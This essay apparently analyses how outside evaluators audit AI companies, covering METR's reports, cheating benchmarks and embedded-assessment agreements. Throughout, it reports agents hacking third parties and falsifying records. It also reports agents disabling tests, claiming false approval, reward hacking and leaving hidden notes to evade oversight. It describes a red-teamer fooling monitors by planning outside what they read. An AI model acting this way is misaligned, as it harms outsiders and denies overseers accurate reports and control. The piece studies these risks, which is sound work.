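which for B is 10 / (200,000 × 0.1), or 500 per million. B's agents are 20 times as likely as A's to cause an incident on a given run. If B then improves its monitoring until it catches half of all incidents, its count will rise from 10 to 50 although its agents behave exactly as before. A company that expects bad headlines about such a rise has a reason to leave its monitoring alone.

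Even the number of runs can be misleading, because many runs give an agent no chance to do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns the hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be from 11% to 35%. But when Anthropic searched 481 million of its own transcripts, it found four intrusions, about one in 120 million.

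These figures are compatible because all 43 of the institute's runs combined a hacking task with a live connection, while most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity to attack anyone. An auditor should therefore count opportunities to attack, which requires deciding what qualifies as one.

The chance of detection is even harder to measure, because nobody can count unnoticed incidents. NIST, the US standards agency, asks readers to treat its figures on cheating in AI tests as a description of what its tool detected, not as a claim about how any model behaves. Its staff checked every case the tool reported as successful cheating, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the tool missed.

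*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to a usable rate because it examines a defined set of 8,600 sessions in which agents did real programming work. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in about 2% of the sessions (around 170). Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their code. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. The 2% rates would hold for programming in general only if these sessions were typical.

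### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in February and March 2026 to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR published its Frontier Risk Report on May 19 and summarised the work in its *Progress Report* (2026).

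METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

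METR assessed agents' motives by looking at real incidents, the incentives that the companies' training created, and the companies' own experiments. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

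For evidence on opportunity, METR drew on a three-week exercise in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but planned the attacks in notes that the monitors did not read. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read those notes. METR also found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so it concluded that it would be very hard for them to do what the researcher had done.

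This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a monitor reading a model's reasoning will notice when that reasoning is misleading. Mythos 5's reasoning later misled Anthropic's monitor.

METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The limits METR found apply only if the company is actually investigating. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving each other notes on an internal server on May 12, a week before METR published, and were still doing so in July.

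According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. The companies had no editorial control over the public report. A company therefore couldn't delete a conclusion it disliked, but it could withhold facts that might have persuaded a sceptic. This is still better than letting companies edit the conclusions, as long as readers remember that some of the supporting evidence may be missing.

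METR argues that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model on its release day. METR is probably right, because developers use their models internally before selling them, and an agent that never reaches customers can still do damage, as OpenAI's research prototype did at Hugging Face.

### What 44 incidents can establish

METR's evidence on motive included a collection of cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. The collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases. METR built it for the report and updates it when it finds new cases. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and METR believes most of those happened during real use. The participating companies contributed the other two anonymously.

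METR scored each incident for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the task's limits, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or a shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier by difficulty. Seven of the incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), so the model was ranking incidents from its own record. METR has published its prompts and scores, so readers can at least check for leniency.

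In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. These counts don't measure how often agents in general behave this way, because METR chose cases it found interesting. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only those that stood out in a quick review.

The sources are just as uneven. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Google and Meta supplied none. This is good evidence that Anthropic describes its models' misconduct in more detail than the others do. It is very poor evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more, and ranking the companies by this count would reward those that disclose less.

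METR's collection is much more useful for finding patterns in the failures. Agents cut corners to complete difficult tasks and often lied about it. The same description fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which had impossible tasks, and the Claude model that broke into a stranger's machine after accidentally disabling its own target. Neither case was public when METR published the collection.

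METR also reports that no agent in the collection took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be in the collection. METR concedes more broadly that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Its later work gives more reason for this concern. The agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their records, and METR warns in an October entry in its *Updates* that AI agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

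### Why METR agreed with Anthropic but not with its argument

An auditor can also examine a company's whole argument that its systems are safe. Anthropic publishes such an argument every few months, and METR has reviewed several. The latest, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and is 186 pages long. Its most formal part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

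The rating depends on several claims. Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so a badly behaved model would struggle to do great harm unseen. It then argues that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if some of the earlier claims were wrong.

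To get to "very unlikely" for hidden misalignment, Anthropic combines four weaker arguments. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these particular models received, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic calls each of the four grounds for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each one cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If the four are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of

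3⁴ = 81.

Arguments that would all fail for the same reason may be worth little more than one argument. The obvious shared weakness is that a model may notice when someone is testing it and behave better. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

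Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low as of July. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

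METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It did not rely much on Anthropic's safeguards or on Anthropic's success in training the models to behave. A model that can't run a large hidden operation is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if its training has gone badly wrong, so METR could accept the rating while rejecting most of the case for the models' good character.

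Relying on models' limited ability is a problem because developers are working hard to remove those limits. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that risk from the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly for the same reason. A year later, the same reason supported a worse rating for far more capable models. The August report covered models as of July 15, and METR had already tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time its review came out. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, readers can't assume it was still low in December.

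METR also read examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though the rating stayed the same. The public therefore knows that the withheld examples count against the monitoring, but can't judge how much.

METR could hardly weigh it fully either. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They had no logs from which to calculate how often monitoring failed. Like METR's own 44 incidents, the examples could therefore refute a claim that a control always works, but they couldn't establish how often it fails.

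Six days later, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gave some support to METR's doubts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company told investors its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might fail to detect subtle misbehaviour. Companies include many warnings in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence of how large the gaps are.

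Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says the company's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic had by then given six METR staff employee-level access, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports.

### An audit that readers can't check

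METR's next audit examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up is not an incident, but it affects how long any finding about safety will stay true. METR had far better access for this audit, but the work was much harder for outsiders to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees.

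METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had ruled out growth in computing power as the reason and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change. The estimate had a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves. The result might not apply to messier work that is hard to grade.

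In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public August report said the speedup from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was accurate, but leaving out the uncertainty made it misleadingly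 reassuring, even without any redaction of secret data.

METR could correct that impression, but Anthropic then redacted much of METR's work, which limited how precisely METR could state its estimates. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR concluded that it had seen none that would. That may be its most important finding for anyone planning ahead, but readers cannot check the analysis behind it.

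Readers of METR's public report can't easily test the finding against public data. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails only when the internal models are added, and their scores came from Anthropic. Readers who disagree about the finding therefore can't settle the question from the public report.

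Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, because a list of what does and doesn't slow down research would be very useful to a competitor. But a company could make the same argument about almost any interesting finding, and Anthropic itself decided that it justified these redactions, two weeks before selling shares to the public.

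As in the OpenAI investigation, METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing, but that wouldn't tell readers whether METR had made a mistake. There is some reason to trust METR here, since its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find substantial acceleration. A stronger safeguard would be to let a second group of outsiders read the full version under the same secrecy and publish whether they agreed. Any leak to competitors would be limited to material METR had already seen.

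The October review was published intact, even though its terms let Anthropic suppress it. The November work had milder terms but was published without some of its key evidence, probably because the October team had much less to reveal. A company's formal rights over a report are a poor guide to how much of the evidence will reach the public, and deeper access may well lead to heavier redaction.

### Testing models from outside

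Anyone can avoid redaction by testing models that are already on sale. On December 1 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives cheating rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, while the rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

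These figures have several strengths that the 44 incidents lack. Gray Swan tested every model on the same scenarios and knows how many times it ran them. No developer could keep an embarrassing result out of the table, and Gray Swan lets others examine and reuse the data.

Even 0.8% is less comforting than it looks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such temptations many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be

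1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

However, 25 scenarios are a small sample of the ways to cheat, no matter how often the testers repeat them. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of the runs of every scenario. The first model has one specific flaw that its developer could probably find and fix, while the second is slightly unreliable throughout.

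A rival benchmark illustrates how much the choice of scenarios matters. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that CheatBench, run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%, almost three times Gray Swan's figure. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, and Muse Spark 1.3 was second at 39%. Any OpenAI models in that comparison must therefore have had rates above 39%, although OpenAI's models take the top four places in Gray Swan's. The two groups may have tested different versions, but a buyer who wanted to know which company's agents cheat least would still get a different answer from each table.

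Instructions also affect how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A benchmark rate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt on particular tasks. This limitation, and the possibility that a model may recognise the test, are reasons to sympathise with METR's decision to give such benchmarks little weight in its Frontier Risk Report. But METR's alternative, a collection of real incidents, could not have shown that one model cheats dozens of times as often as another on the same tasks. Differences as large as those in Gray Swan's table are unlikely to come entirely from the choice of scenarios.

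Gray Swan also has commercial relationships with the industry it measures. It runs private evaluations for AI labs and built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The results offer some reassurance, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for the best Google model.

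The tracker's larger limitation is that it covers only models that outsiders can use, so it would not have included OpenAI's internal prototype, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Gray Swan also cannot find out whether a developer's staff read their alerts.

| Method | What reviewers examined | Most useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, incidents and monitoring at four companies | What agents could do, and what their misconduct has in common | How common misconduct is, and cases that companies did not catch or disclose |
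| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Weak steps in the company's argument | Whatever Anthropic left out of that report |
| METR's November assessment | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | A trend that is hard to see in public models | Messier work that is hard to grade; readers also can't check the redacted findings |
| Gray Swan's test for cheating | Available models in 25 scenarios | Comparing models on the same tasks | Internal models, real use and the company's controls |

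### Whether an audit can miss the serious event

Critics worry that a company can pass an audit shortly before, or even after, a disaster. Auditors check whether a monitoring system exists, whether staff follow the procedure and whether the paperwork is complete, but these checks don't guarantee that anyone will notice the one case that matters.

The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose a company's staff handle 3,000 alerts in a year and badly misjudge one that is dangerous. An auditor who checks 60 of them at random has a 98% chance of missing it, and could then honestly report excellent compliance. Checking the most severe alerts first would help only if the company had recognised the dangerous one as severe. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June 27 alarm and advised that the test could continue.

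Controls can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, and revised one of its earlier risk ratings for the worse. If a reviewer had asked during those months whether Anthropic had such a filter, the company would have said yes and believed it.

METR's most awkward example is its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, which examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. METR had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and thought the company had mostly represented the evidence clearly. Neither knew that an early version of the model had broken into a third party's machine in January. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)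 that it found the intrusion only in August. By then METR had also completed the Frontier Risk Report, for which it had looked for this kind of conduct at Anthropic. METR could not have found the incident by reading the evidence more carefully, because Anthropic itself did not know about it.

This is a strong objection to treating an audit as proof of safety, but a weaker one to auditing at all, because METR's audit did not declare the companies safe. In May, METR warned them that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks and that the danger would grow within months. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in much the way one would have expected from that warning. METR had identified the type of failure but missed the individual cases. Someone at OpenAI still had to connect the general warning to a strange message board on a package server, and nobody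 was obliged to act on METR's findings.

Auditors could also learn from the critics' objection. After a serious incident, they should check whether the last audit examined the control that failed and, if so, why it missed the problem. METR could do this for January's intrusion. It reviewed the case for the safety of the model involved in March, included another instance of that model's misbehavior in the incident collection, and signed an agreement with Anthropic in September to investigate the intrusion.

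## Evaluators placed inside the companies

METR had to agree terms with Anthropic before investigating the January intrusion, and with OpenAI before investigating the Hugging Face attack. An *embedded evaluator* (OpenAI says "embedded assessor") is an outside reviewer with standing access to a company. When something goes wrong, such a reviewer should already have a desk, a laptop and some knowledge of the systems, and so should not have to negotiate access.

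### What standing access could add

METR received the large set of transcripts 27 days after the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack, while an evaluator already working inside the company could have started the day after the alert.

An embedded evaluator might have helped even earlier, when OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the June 27 alarm and advised that the test could go on. The evaluator could have asked what the agents were writing on their message board, but only if they had seen the alarm or talked to the people handling it. An evaluator whose contract covered only training data would probably have known no more about the alarm than Hugging Face did.

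*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September, argues that evaluators on site can investigate more deeply and change direction when they find something. The company can also keep tighter control of its secrets. Companies have reason to want this, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

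GovAI wants these assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. It says they should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. Continuity matters because no one knows when an incident will happen. If a serious incident is equally likely in any week of the year, an evaluator who stays for six weeks has about a 12% chance (6/52) of being there when it happens, and one who stays for four months has about a one-in-three chance.

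### From September's promises to November's agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment in a post calling for developers to pace the frontier of AI. On September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both companies then signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

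Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, welcomed the promises. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promises might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access.

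The negotiations had been difficult. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source in the Reuters story, which NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

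Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which also provides access like an employee's.

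On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The table is based on the terms that the companies and evaluators have made public, and "unclear" marks those that remain uncertain.

| Arrangement | Task and duration | What evaluators can see | Talking to staff | Payment | Publication |
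|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; duration unclear | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them; no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague, with the same exceptions | None, under METR's usual policy | No veto; Anthropic can redact within narrow categories |
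| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing models, attacking them, and checking that they behave as intended; duration unclear | Less than METR for now | Unclear | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's rights |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; duration unclear | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | None, under METR's usual policy | METR's findings, after redaction |
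| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice; four months | Code, data, models and training records within an agreed scope | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Unclear | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | None, but OpenAI covers computing | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
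| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs; duration unclear | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### How the terms would work

A large practical advantage of METR's agreement with Anthropic is that METR doesn't have to know what to ask for. The six METR staff at Anthropic have company computers and office space, and Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, so a METR researcher could hear about a broken monitor over lunch. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, had to guess what to ask about cross-check.

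METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But even narrow categories of redaction can cover a lot. Three weeks after the announcement, METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research came out without much of its key evidence.

METR has a much smaller area to examine at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. This is a sensible place to look, since OpenAI believes training rewarded some of the habits behind the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and Mowshowitz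 notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. There is good reason to want it, because an earlier exercise found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. In that exercise, which METR published in October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system.

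Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model's attempt to defeat the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

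Claims like these are easier to test than a general assurance that a company is careful. One clear counterexample would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming it would be much harder because Apollo can examine only the models and periods OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI may also withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold evidence just because it is unfavourable.

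An unusual rule also bars Apollo from publishing a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo must either get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

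The rule has a fair purpose, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours. It does the most harm when a conversation is the only evidence, which might be the case if nobody wrote down why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. An NTSB investigator could question the same engineer under oath at a hearing and publish the testimony. Apollo might be able to say only that it had asked OpenAI to confirm something and OpenAI had refused.

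Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Under these terms, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is useful only if the committee acts on the findings, and the committee does not publish its decisions.

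The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar tendency in an internal-only model this winter, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Goodfire's work is hardly an outside review in the same sense. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for the findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check on OpenAI.

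### The argument over "employee-like access"

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, whose group helped find the German wiki, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

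METR could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents coordinated because it had the agents' message board. None of the four assessors can get the equivalent record for the company's employees, which is Slack. Slack messages would show what staff thought at the time, so without them the assessors would have trouble finding out who had ignored a warning.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams and can dictate different terms to each group. Transluce says OpenAI may screen its staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening people who will handle secrets is normal, and Anthropic presumably does so too. Screening would become a problem if OpenAI used it to exclude researchers who had criticised the company. Mowshowitz's more basic complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices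 and commitments.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

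The access is deeper than most outsiders have had. Transluce will see a model's raw reasoning, and Apollo will be able to question partly trained versions of a model. The four groups also accepted the terms, and Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse for falling short, because the promise was clear enough without them. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards in October, as Tom's Guide notes, and still gave METR much broader access. Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

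Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, though it could still do so later. Transluce plans a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

The first serious problem may already have arisen. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo's right to describe such limits publicly is therefore one of the most useful parts of its agreement.

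### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack. Two of the three believe the dismissals were linked to their communication with evaluators. The ostensible reason, Mowshowitz writes, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

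These two explanations could describe the same conduct. A company has to be able to punish an employee who gives away its secrets, even to a well-meaning outsider, and an employee who helps investigators may honestly think the agreement covers a document. Judging the dismissals would require knowing exactly what the three shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had punished similar lapses elsewhere, and none of this is public.

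Whatever the truth, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more careful. Someone at OpenAI who notices a problem now has to work out which assessor covers it, whether they are on the approved list, and whether they could be fired for mentioning it. Many people would say nothing. Anthropic's rule is easier to follow because staff may share anything outside a few named categories.

All three researchers criticised the November terms. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Both have a personal grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support much of their criticism.

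### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets this standard poorly, because Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

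A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports. The letter doesn't require evaluators to work unpaid, and it probably shouldn't, since listed companies pay the accountants who audit them. But US law stops those accountants from selling the same client many kinds of consulting, because a firm that hopes to win a large contract has a reason to be lenient in the audit. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's fees, but its joint business group promotes Anthropic's models, so announcing that those models are unsafe would be more awkward.

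The nonprofits have less of this problem, but they still have some. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing the company's methods for preventing covert misbehaviour, so it may now have to judge training that its own research influenced. That work gives Apollo useful knowledge of the systems but may also bias it. Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. The refusal is a good sign of its independence, although it might receive another offer.

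Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for future access. METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected its judgment calls. Embedding may make this pressure worse. Transluce will write its first report while settling the details of a second, larger assessment, and OpenAI will decide how much access that one gets. The protocols for OpenAI's assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to stop them moving straight into jobs at the company, but neither addresses an organisation's wish to be invited again.

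A longer contract would help if the company couldn't end it over an unwelcome finding. Meta can't have a member of the Oversight Board removed for an unpopular ruling, and an embedded evaluator could have similar protection. Publishing every refused request, as Transluce intends to do, should also make it more embarrassing for a company to punish a critical evaluator by cutting its access.

METR is less constrained by money than many nonprofits. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, enough to pay its staff without taking fees from the companies. It has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing one would not leave it without work. But the public now relies on METR for much of what it knows about both companies, and any mistake in METR's methods could affect its findings about each.

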